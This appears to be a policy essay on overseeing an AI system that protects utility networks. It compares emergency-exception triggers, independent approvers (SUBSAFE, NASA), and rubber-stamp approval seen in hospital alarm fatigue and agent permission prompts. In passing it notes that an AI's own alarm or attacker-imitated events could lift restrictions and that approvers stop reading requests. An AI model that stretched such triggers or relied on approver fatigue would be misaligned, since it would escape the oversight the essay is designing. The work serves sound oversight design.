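Under 91.3, a pilot has to send a written report only if the FAA asks for one. However, *14 C.F.R. § 135.19*, which covers commuter and on-demand flights, requires a complete report of every deviation within ten working days.

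Neither the nuclear clause nor the aviation clause lists the events that count as emergencies. The NRC acknowledged that its proposal gave little guidance on which situations qualified, and asked the public for suggestions.

### Whether the clauses have stayed rare

In 1982 the NRC expected plants to use its clause rarely, but that forecast isn't evidence of how often they have used it since. Readers can start checking with the NRC's public searches of event notifications and event reports, because plants must report each use under a dedicated code. Pilots' reports under 91.3 would be harder to interpret, because a small number could mean either that pilots seldom break the rules or that the FAA seldom asks for reports. Without reliable figures, neither clause proves that an emergency exception can stay rare.

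If the clauses are rarely used, a likely reason is that using them tends to have unwelcome consequences. A plant in enough trouble to need 50.54(x) has probably stopped generating power or soon will, and its decision will face a review. A pilot who breaks a rule to land quickly may end up at the wrong airport with annoyed passengers. NASA's launch waivers, by contrast, let the shuttle keep flying.

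The NRC has a separate procedure for requests to keep a plant running. Suppose a pump fails and the repair will take longer than the plant's technical specifications allow. The plant would normally have to shut down, but under the procedure described in the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019), it can ask the NRC not to enforce the limit for a short time. The plant has to show that, with extra precautions, continuing to run would cause no net increase in risk. The NRC considers whether the plant should have planned ahead, and it doesn't allow the procedure for routine maintenance. It estimates that the paperwork takes 85 hours on average.

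There can be good safety reasons to grant such a request, because shutting down and restarting a reactor has its own risks, and a sudden shutdown can disturb an unstable electricity grid. But the plant also has a financial reason to ask, so it makes sense that the regulator decides. In a separate rule on urgent licence changes, the NRC defines an "emergency situation" as one in which delay would force a plant to shut down, reduce its output or stay offline, but the plant can't exempt itself from the rules on those grounds.

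This arrangement fits the explanation based on cost but does not prove it. Even if plants asked for enforcement discretion 20 times as often as they used 50.54(x), slow repairs might be 20 times as common as accidents. A fair test would compare how often plants used each procedure when they were eligible for it.

Sometimes, though, people could use an emergency clause and lose little at the time, so the later review or report has to discourage abuse. One of the NRC's reasons for the clause was that a routine test might fall due during an emergency and distract the crew. Skipping the test would be sensible, but it would also save work. Similarly, a pilot who set off with too little fuel might have to break a rule to land safely, yet still reach the planned destination on time.

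Each use of the exception saves time and work, so the utilities' company would have even less reason to hold back and needs a stricter trigger than a pilot does. It should also offer staff a slower, ordinary way to request more time or authority, as the NRC does, or they will be tempted to present inconveniences as emergencies.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger can depend on an observable event, an official declaration, an operator's judgement or a rival's conduct. Each type misses some emergencies and can be stretched to cover situations that are not emergencies.

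| Trigger | What it misses | How people can stretch it |
|---|---|---|
| An observable event, such as an intruder on a control network | Dangers that the author did not foresee or that nobody can detect | They accept weaker and weaker signs of the event |
| An official declaration | Attacks that are too fast or too local for officials to notice | They use a general declaration to justify unrelated actions |
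| The operator's judgement | Dangers that a tired or inexperienced operator does not recognize | They call any difficulty an emergency |
| A rival's conduct | Almost every real emergency | They treat any competitor's move as a reason |

If the trigger is an observable event, an auditor can check later whether it happened. But an attacker can imitate such an event, and if the company accepts the AI system's own alarm as proof, a mistake by the system could lift the restrictions on it.

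A company can't issue an official emergency declaration for its own convenience. US reactor rules have a separate clause that relies on such declarations. According to the eCFR, it covers a national security emergency established by an act of Congress or by an order or directive. Such a declaration suits decisions about the whole country, but it doesn't establish whether a particular substation is in danger. A government might declare an emergency because of a conflict abroad, and a company could then lift the restrictions on its AI system on networks that nobody had attacked.

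The nuclear and aviation clauses both rely on the operator's judgement, within limits. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner in 1982, understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications, so he wanted a senior reactor operator to make the decision. At the utilities' company, the person who decides whether there is an emergency should likewise know why the AI system normally needs approval to block traffic to a substation.

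A rival's conduct is a poor emergency trigger because a competitor's product launch doesn't create a danger that has to be dealt with before anyone can be consulted. Such a trigger also wouldn't cover an intruder's attack when no competitor has done anything. OpenAI's clause on rivals may still be a sensible way to reconsider a policy.

The best trigger for the utilities' company is probably an observable event combined with judgement. Once the event has happened, a person decides whether the ordinary rules can deal with it.

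### A weak trigger and a strong one

A weak version of the company's trigger might read: "The company may use the exception when there is a heightened threat and faster action would help to protect customers." It is weak because faster action would nearly always help a little, and "heightened" has no meaning until someone defines the normal level of threat.

A stronger version would let the company use the exception for one utility if all of these are true:

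- An engineer has confirmed, from records that the AI system cannot alter, that an intruder is active on the utility's control network.
- The intruder could cut off power or damage equipment before the engineers on the agreed rota could approve the necessary steps.
- No step that the ordinary rules allow, including one that an engineer can approve in time, would clearly give adequate protection.

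The AI system could then take only the steps needed to stop that intruder.

The last two conditions follow the nuclear clause, and the limit on what the AI system may do follows the aviation clause. The agreed rota matters because the company could otherwise create emergencies by employing too few engineers. A busy week with two engineers off sick would no longer qualify. But if both were ill on the night of a real attack, the company could not use an exception it needed under this wording, so the rota should include substitutes.

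### A confirmed intrusion

On a Saturday night, an intruder uses stolen logins to open breakers at a substation, and switches to a new login whenever an engineer disables one. Both triggers allow the exception, but the strong one lets the AI system act without approval only at the utility under attack, while the weak one also lets it do so at every other utility the company serves.

The strong trigger takes longer because an engineer has to confirm the intrusion. Suppose confirming it takes ten minutes and approving one action takes two. If the AI system needs to take 300 actions, approving them individually would take ten hours, so the exception would still save nine hours and fifty minutes.

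Not every confirmed intrusion would qualify. If the intruder had only one login, the engineer could approve disabling it in two minutes, so the company would not need the exception.

### A credible warning

On a Friday, a government agency warns the company that a group that has attacked other utilities plans to attack one of the company's customers that weekend. The weak trigger allows the exception at once, but the strong one does not, because nobody has found an intruder and there is still time to prepare. The company can call in more engineers and ask the utility to close remote connections. An engineer can also approve specific steps in advance, such as blocking a supplier's connection if it starts sending commands to breakers.

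Waiting could do harm if the attack does come, because the AI system would lose the ten minutes that an engineer needs to confirm it. But suppose that only one such warning in 20 is followed by an attack. Under the weak trigger, the company would run its AI system without approval for 72 hours after each of the 20 warnings, which adds up to 60 days of extra risk to save ten minutes once. If ten minutes could decide whether a city loses power, approving a few specific steps in advance would be safer than removing the approval requirement for everything.

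### A permanently high level of attacks

In the third case, attackers probe the utilities' networks thousands of times a day, and almost all the attempts fail. The official threat level has been "high" for a year. The company could use the exception every day under the weak trigger. The strong trigger would exclude failed attempts, although any intrusion that got through could still qualify.

A constant threat can't serve as an emergency trigger because the exception would apply every day and so replace the rule. FAA guidance quoted by Rupprecht Law describes an in-flight emergency as "unexpected and unforeseen". After a year of continuous attacks, another day of them doesn't fit that description.

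A numerical threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose the company allows the exception whenever it sees more than 1,000 attempts in a day. If it now sees 500 a day and that figure grows 5% a month, ordinary days will pass the threshold in about 14 months, without anyone relaxing the rule. The company could instead compare each day with the average for the previous month, but then a large and lasting increase would stop counting as unusual after a few weeks. Neither threshold measures whether any attack is succeeding.

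The threat may still be a good reason to give the AI system more freedom. If attacks come too often for engineers to keep up, the company should hire more engineers or openly change the ordinary rule for the actions that cause the delay, as the Pentagon did for certain defensive weapons.

### A crisis that nobody foresaw

One objection to a narrow trigger is that it will fail in a crisis its author didn't imagine. Three Mile Island is good evidence for this. During the accident, the operators needed to close off the accumulators, tanks that use nitrogen to push emergency cooling water into the reactor, because the nitrogen could have entered the core. According to the NRC, the technical specifications prohibited this while pressure in the cooling system was still substantial, because nobody had foreseen the need when the plant was licensed.

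The NRC could have added this situation to a list of permitted exceptions, but the next accident would probably have been different. The agency noted that several pieces of equipment might fail at once, or that an accident might take a course that the emergency procedures did not cover. So it did not specify what had to cause the emergency, and instead limited the clause by how urgent the action was, what it was for, and whether there was a permitted alternative.

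By this standard, the strong trigger is too narrow. Suppose a supplier's faulty update starts shutting down control equipment at one substation after another. The company could not use the exception because there is no intruder, even though the AI system might be able to stop the update from spreading. The first condition should therefore also cover ongoing disruption of the control network from other causes, and the AI system should be allowed to take only the steps needed to stop that disruption. The credible warning and the permanently high level of attacks would still not qualify. The wider wording makes it easier to argue that an event qualifies, so the other two conditions and the later review become more important.

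A narrow trigger is also less risky for the company than for a nuclear plant. Before 1983, a plant's staff had no lawful way to take a prohibited action in time. At the company, an engineer can still approve any step the AI system proposes, so the company can respond to a crisis that doesn't fit the trigger, only more slowly. The main danger is a crisis in which the system can't reach an engineer, perhaps because the attack has also cut the phone lines. The company should decide in advance which few reversible steps the system may take then, and write them into the ordinary rules.

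## Making the approver independent of the schedule

Even with a well-written trigger, someone has to decide whether a situation meets it. Mulloy, who waived NASA's launch constraint six times, was also responsible for having the boosters ready to launch. The utilities' company would create the same conflict if it let the manager responsible for its costs and customers approve the use of its exception. One solution is to give the decision to an independent technical authority. This body owns a safety requirement, is the only one that can approve departures from it, and is not responsible for schedule or cost. After NASA lost Columbia, the accident investigators cited the US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, as an example of how this can work.

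### The loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, U.S. Navy*, told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and the engine room flooded. In its account, salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew needed compressed air to force water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the pipes that carried it.

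Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the submarine. They found that 14% were substandard. If the untested joints were similar, Thresher had more than 400 substandard joints.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the accident.

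### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Separate programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) described the purpose in almost the same terms ten years after Sullivan's testimony. Because the scope is narrow, the Navy can list every part the rules cover and apply them strictly.

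Under SUBSAFE, the Navy will certify a submarine only if it has what it calls objective quality evidence, such as a signed record of a weld or the results of a pressure test. Sullivan testified that without such evidence there is no basis for certification, "no matter who did the work or how ...". A missing record is enough to stop certification, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to argue on the night before Challenger's launch that the boosters would fail.

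Three offices share responsibility. Program managers look after cost, schedule and performance, the technical authority sets the standards, and the safety and quality assurance office checks that everyone complies. Any of the three can stop certification until a problem is resolved. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls this a separation of powers. She explains that program managers can choose only among options that the technical authority has found acceptable.

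According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a Navy program manager cannot adjust a requirement without approval from both the technical authority and the office that checks compliance. A request for a waiver goes to a "warrant holder", an expert whom the Navy has formally put in charge of one technical area. The warrant holder must identify the risks, discuss them with the program manager and the compliance office, and answer for the decision. The investigators thought NASA's requirements were also clearly documented, but easier to waive.

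Before each submarine goes to sea, the Navy audits its records and inspects a sample of the installed equipment. It also periodically audits the organizations that do the work, including its own headquarters. Every year, staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and are reminded that people were dying as it happened. This training seems well suited to the problem in the near-miss experiments, where people grew bolder after events that left no visible damage.

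SUBSAFE's offices are less separate than this description suggests. NASA (2002), in a comparison of the two organizations, noted that one admiral held two posts, one in charge of buying new submarines and the other in charge of supporting those in service. The safety office was a division of his directorate. Sullivan testified a year later that the holders of those two posts gave the final signature on certification. The protection came mainly from the other offices' power to stop the process and from a different directorate's final authority over technical requirements.

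### Whether SUBSAFE prevented losses

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. Orzalli, a former chairman of SUBSAFE's oversight committee, writes that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the program's first 50 years. At the old rate it would have lost about 17, so luck alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

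However, submarines had already become safer before SUBSAFE. From the end of the Second World War to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines outside combat, about one every six years: Cochino after battery explosions in 1949, Stickleback after a collision in 1958, and Thresher in 1963.

Sullivan also told Congress that SUBSAFE would probably not have prevented the loss of Scorpion. We should apply the same test to the earlier losses. A program concerned with pipe joints and ballast systems would probably not have saved Cochino or Stickleback either, which leaves one relevant loss in about 18 years. If such losses occurred at random at that rate, the Navy would have had about a 6% chance of getting through the next 50 years without one (e^(−50/18) ≈ 0.06). This calculation may still overstate SUBSAFE's effect, because the Navy started the program in response to an accident, and a period that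 ends with an accident tends to make the earlier risk look higher than it was.

SUBSAFE very likely made submarines safer. The details of Thresher's loss are better evidence of this than the count of submarines lost. Inspectors had found weak joints, and SUBSAFE required the Navy to check such joints and keep proof.

It is harder to say whether the offices' independence explains the safety record, because the Navy had already gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine when it made the safety office an independent organization in September 1985. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, sets technical requirements and checks compliance within one organization. By 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an upper bound of about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years.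 A three-way split is therefore not the only arrangement that can work, but in both Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, the people in charge of the safety requirements are not responsible for the schedule.

SUBSAFE also drifted. The Navy ordered an evaluation of the program in 1984, and reviewers found that past success had led to complacency. Staff had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. Normalization of deviance can therefore still develop under an independent authority. But the Navy found the problem before it lost a submarine, partly because the new safety office's audits had found discrepancies. NASA's managers received similar warnings before Columbia and did not correct the problem in time.

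The Navy also had advantages that AI developers lack. It is the only customer for its submarines, and no rival takes its business if one is late. By the 1990s it was building only about one every two years, so staff had time to examine each one. These conditions make it easier to say no, but they can't be the whole explanation, because NASA also had few shuttles and no competitor that could fly the same missions. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks, so whoever can delay it will need stronger protection from pressure than a Navy engineer does.

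The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also described the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that independently checks rockets before they carry US Air Force payloads. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial launches. Some of the gap may come from differences in the rockets or in how much customers were willing to spend. But the arrangement is useful to copy because the checker works for the buyer, not the company that wants to launch.

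### NASA's safety office after Challenger

After Challenger, the Presidential Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The agency created a headquarters office in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it never gave the office that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

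The safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 1990, the US General Accounting Office concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" and called for central funding. NASA had still not introduced it when Columbia was lost 13 years later.

By then, the shuttle program was buying safety work from the centres, and its budget limited how much it could buy. A safety engineer who delayed a launch was causing trouble for the program that funded the engineer's job. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief held four roles across the centre, the shuttle program and headquarters. Before each launch, the chief ran a safety review for headquarters that was supposed to be independent but covered the chief's own work.

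NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. But safety staff couldn't do detailed analyses of their own, so they had to accept the program's work or argue against people who knew more about it. An auditor who saw only the signature would have thought the check was independent.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration allows approved employees of a manufacturer to check designs on its behalf. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis of the 737 MAX under this arrangement. The arrangement is practical because Boeing's engineers know its planes well and the FAA would need many more staff to do all the work itself. But Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers.

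Working for the regulator did not always protect people from pressure either. In 2020, the House transportation committee reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. If a manager can quietly reverse an expert's refusal, the expert has little power, regardless of who employs them.

SUBSAFE also relies on companies to check their own work. Shipyards have to inspect their welds and formally state that the welds meet the requirements. However, the Navy assigns a government supervisor to each contractor, requires a separate statement from that supervisor, and audits the evidence. The lesson of the 737 MAX is therefore that companies can assess themselves only if someone else can repeat the check and reject the result.

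### The third key and NASA's later technical authority

In 2002, a task force supported by the research organization RAND proposed that NASA, its main contractor, and an independent safety body each hold a "key" to a shuttle launch, so that the safety body could stop any launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not think this was a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations or step in after launch.

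One weakness is that a body unable to do its own analysis will probably approve whenever the other two do. The investigators also wanted the technical authority to own the requirements. They recommended that it be the only body able to grant waivers, that headquarters fund it directly, and that it have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer. A disagreement tested it in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching Discovery until NASA had redesigned parts of the fuel tank that could shed foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because they believed the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

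This was an improvement on the years before Columbia, when concerned engineers could not get their warnings to the managers in charge. Scolese and O'Connor refused openly, and Griffin, the head of the agency, took responsibility for the decision. But he was also responsible for finishing the space station, so the final decision still belonged to someone with a schedule to keep. We can't learn much from the safe landing about who was right, for the same reason that NASA couldn't learn much about the O-rings from 24 safe launches.

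The utilities' company must also decide who can override a refusal. If nobody can, a cautious approver might leave a city without power. A reasonable compromise would let only the chief executive override the approver, in writing, and require the company to tell its board and the affected utility whenever this happens.

### Outside evaluators and auditors for AI

Several recent proposals would have outsiders check AI developers. The outsiders' independence depends on who pays them, whether they can refuse, and who can override a refusal.

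Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would bring in third-party evaluators to help vet and safeguard its technology, according to *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly endorsed the plan. Evaluators who work inside a developer could see problems that outsiders would miss, but helping to vet a model would not necessarily let them stop its release. If Anthropic pays the evaluators and can end their contracts, they will be in much the same position as the safety staff whose work NASA's programs paid for.

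Evaluators may also become too sympathetic to the people they work beside. The Columbia investigators had this concern about quality inspectors whom NASA had placed in the department that prepared shuttles for launch. Long, fixed appointments would at least protect evaluators from being dismissed for an unwelcome finding. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, longer than most schedules or budgets.

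In September, six companies signed a White House accord promising to "self-police" AI development (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Companies usually pay their own auditors, and because the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, a company could carry on despite an auditor's objection. An auditor who reviews records afterwards might discover that the utilities' company misused its exception in March, but only an approver could have refused the request at the time.

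The shared standards that OpenAI has proposed would require a developer to demonstrate that its safeguards are adequate. Engineers call this a safety case, meaning a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, as SUBSAFE puts it on the shipyard. But the value of a safety case depends heavily on who judges it. If the developer's own staff judge it, the process will resemble the safety review at Johnson.

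An industry standards body could judge safety cases instead. It would be more independent if every developer paid a fixed levy, since no single company could then cut the body's budget in response to a refusal. But the developers might all prefer lenient standards, and they could adopt them if they also controlled the board. People from outside the industry would need enough votes to prevent that.

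The refusals known to have held up work at OpenAI came from the company itself. It paused training twice and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, all at some commercial cost. These decisions show that a developer can refuse without an outside approver, but not what would happen if the safety staff wanted to stop and the chief executive wanted to continue.

### Hiring people from nuclear power and aviation

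In October 2026, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports and its current Preparedness Framework. In extracts quoted by Zvi, he wrote that in three and a half years he had not, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping planes or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to rely more on such experts and to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and careful planning. He also called for new science to make sure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching.

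OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that the company also said it was expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with external evaluators. These measures are relevant, but they don't address Robinson's complaint about who works at OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, was more direct in a personal response, calling the core of the criticism "substantial and correct".

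Robinson is probably right that AI companies could learn from people who have handled dangerous technology. Someone who had worked under SUBSAFE might ask for the evidence behind a safeguard before approving a test that relied on it. But NASA and Boeing already employed many people experienced in aerospace safety. NASA's safety staff lacked money, information and authority, and hiring more experts alone would not have solved those problems. An AI company that recruits a nuclear engineer should also determine which decisions that engineer can block.

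The available evidence also differs. The Navy knows how to test whether a joint can withstand the pressure at a given depth. Robinson himself considers alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, a scientific problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Without an adequate test, an expert has no result to demand. The utilities' company has an easier task if it keeps the scope narrow, as SUBSAFE does. Its approver may not be able to prove that the AI system has good intentions, but can check whether it has credentials for only the network under attack.

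### Whether an independent approver is too slow

An attack may leave no time for a committee to meet. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that powerful AI will be needed to protect against rogue agents in real time. He added that the need for defensive systems must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

SUBSAFE's record does not show whether an independent approver can act fast enough in an emergency, because the Navy certifies submarines before they go to sea. Nobody expects a captain to ask headquarters for a waiver while the submarine is flooding. Its evidence applies best to decisions that the utilities' company can make in advance, such as how to word the trigger and which actions the AI system may take. The nuclear clause is a closer comparison for decisions made during an emergency, and it leaves those to the plant's senior staff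 rather than the regulator.

The company can make most of the difficult decisions before an attack. Its technical authority could test reversible steps on a copy of a utility's network and approve them as part of the ordinary rules. One such step might be blocking a supplier's connection if it starts sending commands to breakers. During an attack, the AI system could then take the approved steps immediately, without invoking the exception.

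For anything beyond them, the company needs a duty officer who belongs to the technical authority and can be reached at any hour. The officer would decide whether to invoke the exception but would not have to approve each action. In the earlier example of a confirmed intrusion, the exception saved 9 hours and 50 minutes. If the officer needs five minutes to check the conditions, it still saves 9 hours and 45 minutes.

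Five officers could share the duty, each on call for about ten weeks a year. With two emergencies a year, each officer would handle a real one only about once every two and a half years. The company should therefore run regular drills, some of which should end with the officer refusing the exception.

If nobody can reach the officer, perhaps because the attack has cut the phone lines, a senior engineer could invoke the exception for one hour while others keep trying. Once reached, the officer could let it continue or stop it. With this limit, an attacker who blocks the phones can gain at most an hour of unsupervised action, unless the engineers ignore it. Within a few days, members of the technical authority who were not on duty should review the decision.

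A small company may not have enough staff for a separate technical authority. It could ask each utility to supply the duty officer, much as the Air Force relies on the Aerospace Corporation. The utility has good reason to be careful, because its customers would lose power after a mistake. But it may also want the fastest response, so the officer should come from the utility's engineering staff, not the department that answers complaints.

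## Keeping approval from becoming automatic

Even an approver with no schedule to protect can fall into the habit of saying yes. At the utilities' company, the duty officer might see only two real requests a year to invoke the exception. The engineers who approve the AI system's individual actions on ordinary days see far more requests, nearly all of them harmless. If the engineers start approving requests without reading them, the AI system in effect works as it would under the exception, although nobody has invoked it.

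Hospitals have dealt with this problem for longer than AI companies have, because patient monitors and prescribing software interrupt their staff all day.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention to warnings or requests when most of them need no action. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 publications on the problem and describes a "crying wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make staff distrust the monitors and eventually ignore a real alarm.

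*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms a day for each patient in adult intensive care, or one every 105 seconds. Estimates of the share that need no action vary, but all are high. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* puts it at more than 77%, and a 2013 safety alert put it at 85% to 99%, according to Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety*.

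An alarm can be accurate and still need no action. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. If a patient's heart rate crosses a limit for a few seconds and then recovers, the monitor is correct, but the nurse has nothing to do. A more accurate sensor would not prevent that alarm. Yet most of the 69 publications reviewed in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* describe attempts to prevent false alarms. AI systems cause the same problem when they correctly request permission to run a harmless command.

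The Joint Commission (2013), which accredits American hospitals, issued the safety alert because patients had died. According to ECRI, a patient-safety organization, the Commission received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. The patient died in 80 of them and permanently lost some bodily function in 13. A separate US government database contained 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. The same death could appear in both counts, so they shouldn't be added together. Hospitals also underreport such events, and "alarm-related" doesn't mean that fatigue caused every death. The reports are good evidence that failures involving alarms can kill patients, but they don't establish how often alarm fatigue is the cause.

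### Ignored warnings and sensible overrides

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors can usually override the warning. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a larger review that is not yet peer-reviewed, put the rate at 79.8%.

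Overriding an alert may be the right decision. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, many of which had pharmacists or doctors check whether the overrides were justified. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. So a hospital's override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are dismissing useless warnings or ignoring good ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still lack clear criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present.

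It helps to check whether people respond differently to serious and minor warnings. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts, and 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions. Either the doctors had stopped distinguishing between serious and minor alerts, or the allergy records were about equally unreliable for both.

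People can also keep responding to warnings for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down those drugs. Doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and the annual rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. These alerts were specific to the patient and fairly rare, averaging about 470 a year.

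Even so, doctors accepted only 40% of the alerts about patients with a record of earlier use of such drugs, compared with 96% of the rest. This may be sensible, because having tolerated a drug before can be strong evidence that an allergy alert is safe to override. "Patients have tolerated before" was also one of the most common reasons for overrides in Poly and colleagues' review. But past tolerance is weaker evidence when harm is rare or builds up slowly, as NASA's engineers found with the O-rings.

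### Too many requests, or too few to refuse

Suppose an engineer at the utilities' company receives 1,000 requests from the AI system and should refuse 10 of them. An engineer who approves everything without reading will be right 99% of the time. A careful colleague might catch nine of the 10 dangerous requests but also refuse 2% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 20. Counting the dangerous request that was missed, that makes 21 mistakes, so the colleague is right only 97.9% of the time.

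A manager who looked only at accuracy would prefer the engineer who doesn't read. But the careful engineer stops nine more dangerous actions while making 20 unnecessary refusals, which is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. On a control network, it probably does thousands of times as much. The company should therefore separately track how many dangerous requests its engineers catch and how many harmless ones they refuse.

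Engineers might stop reading requests for two reasons. The first is that they have too many. At two minutes each, 1,000 requests would take more than 33 hours, so nobody could review them properly in a day. The second is that they almost never see a request they should refuse. Someone who has just read 99 harmless requests will expect the next one to be harmless too, even with plenty of time to read it.

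Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. If the company divides the 1,000 requests among 10 engineers, each gets a manageable 100 but will see, on average, only one that deserves refusal. If it can instead identify 900 harmless requests and stop requiring approval for them, one engineer gets 100 requests, 10 of which deserve refusal. This solves both problems if the 900 requests are in fact harmless.

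A limit on requests per hour would help only with overload, and the company would have to decide what happens to requests above the limit. If the AI system could go ahead without approval once it reached the limit, the restriction would no longer apply when the system was most active. The excess requests should wait or go to a second engineer.

### What hospitals have tried

Many hospitals have reduced the number of audible alarms. According to *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, some downgrade alarms from "crisis" to "advisory" or turn them into silent messages. Others widen the range of heart rates that a monitor treats as normal. Widening the range makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in the patient's condition. Hospitals have done this without follow-up data on safety, so having fewer alarms does not show that patients are safer.

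Prescribing software can also screen out unimportant warnings before doctors see them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that used such software, where doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts over three years. That is at least double the rate implied by the two reviews of override rates. But the study didn't compare these practices with similar ones that had no screening, so other differences may explain the higher rate.

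The researchers also checked 496 overrides by the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Even after screening, nearly a third were inappropriate, and some of those put patients at risk of heart damage or a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Prescribers who overrode fewer alerts might have done better.

Reducing the number of alerts is not always enough. The 2024 meta-analysis found high override rates even where hospitals had adjusted their software and substantially cut alerts. One would expect this if most of the remaining alerts were still unhelpful.

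Sometimes a few kinds of request cause much of the problem. At the teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a single combination of two types of blood thinner produced 49.8% of the "very severe" alerts. The utilities' company should check for a similar pattern before it asks its engineers to concentrate harder. For example, it should fix an office printer that keeps reconnecting to the network if half the requests concern that printer.

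Most of this research measures how many alerts staff receive or accept, not whether patients avoid harm. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. In Poly and colleagues' review, five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and all five found that inappropriate overrides increased it. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes this software's effect on patients as unproven. The hospital research therefore provides good evidence that people dismiss most warnings and some evidence that better-chosen warnings get more attention, but much less evidence about how many injuries any remedy prevents.

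### How people approve an AI agent's actions

The best public data on approvals for AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97% by August 2026. The increase does not establish that users became less attentive, because the two figures may cover different users and kinds of prompt.

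Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have switched from checking each step in advance to watching the work as a whole. They also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Watching the whole could be a better use of their attention, because most of a programmer's commands are harmless and many mistakes are easy to undo.

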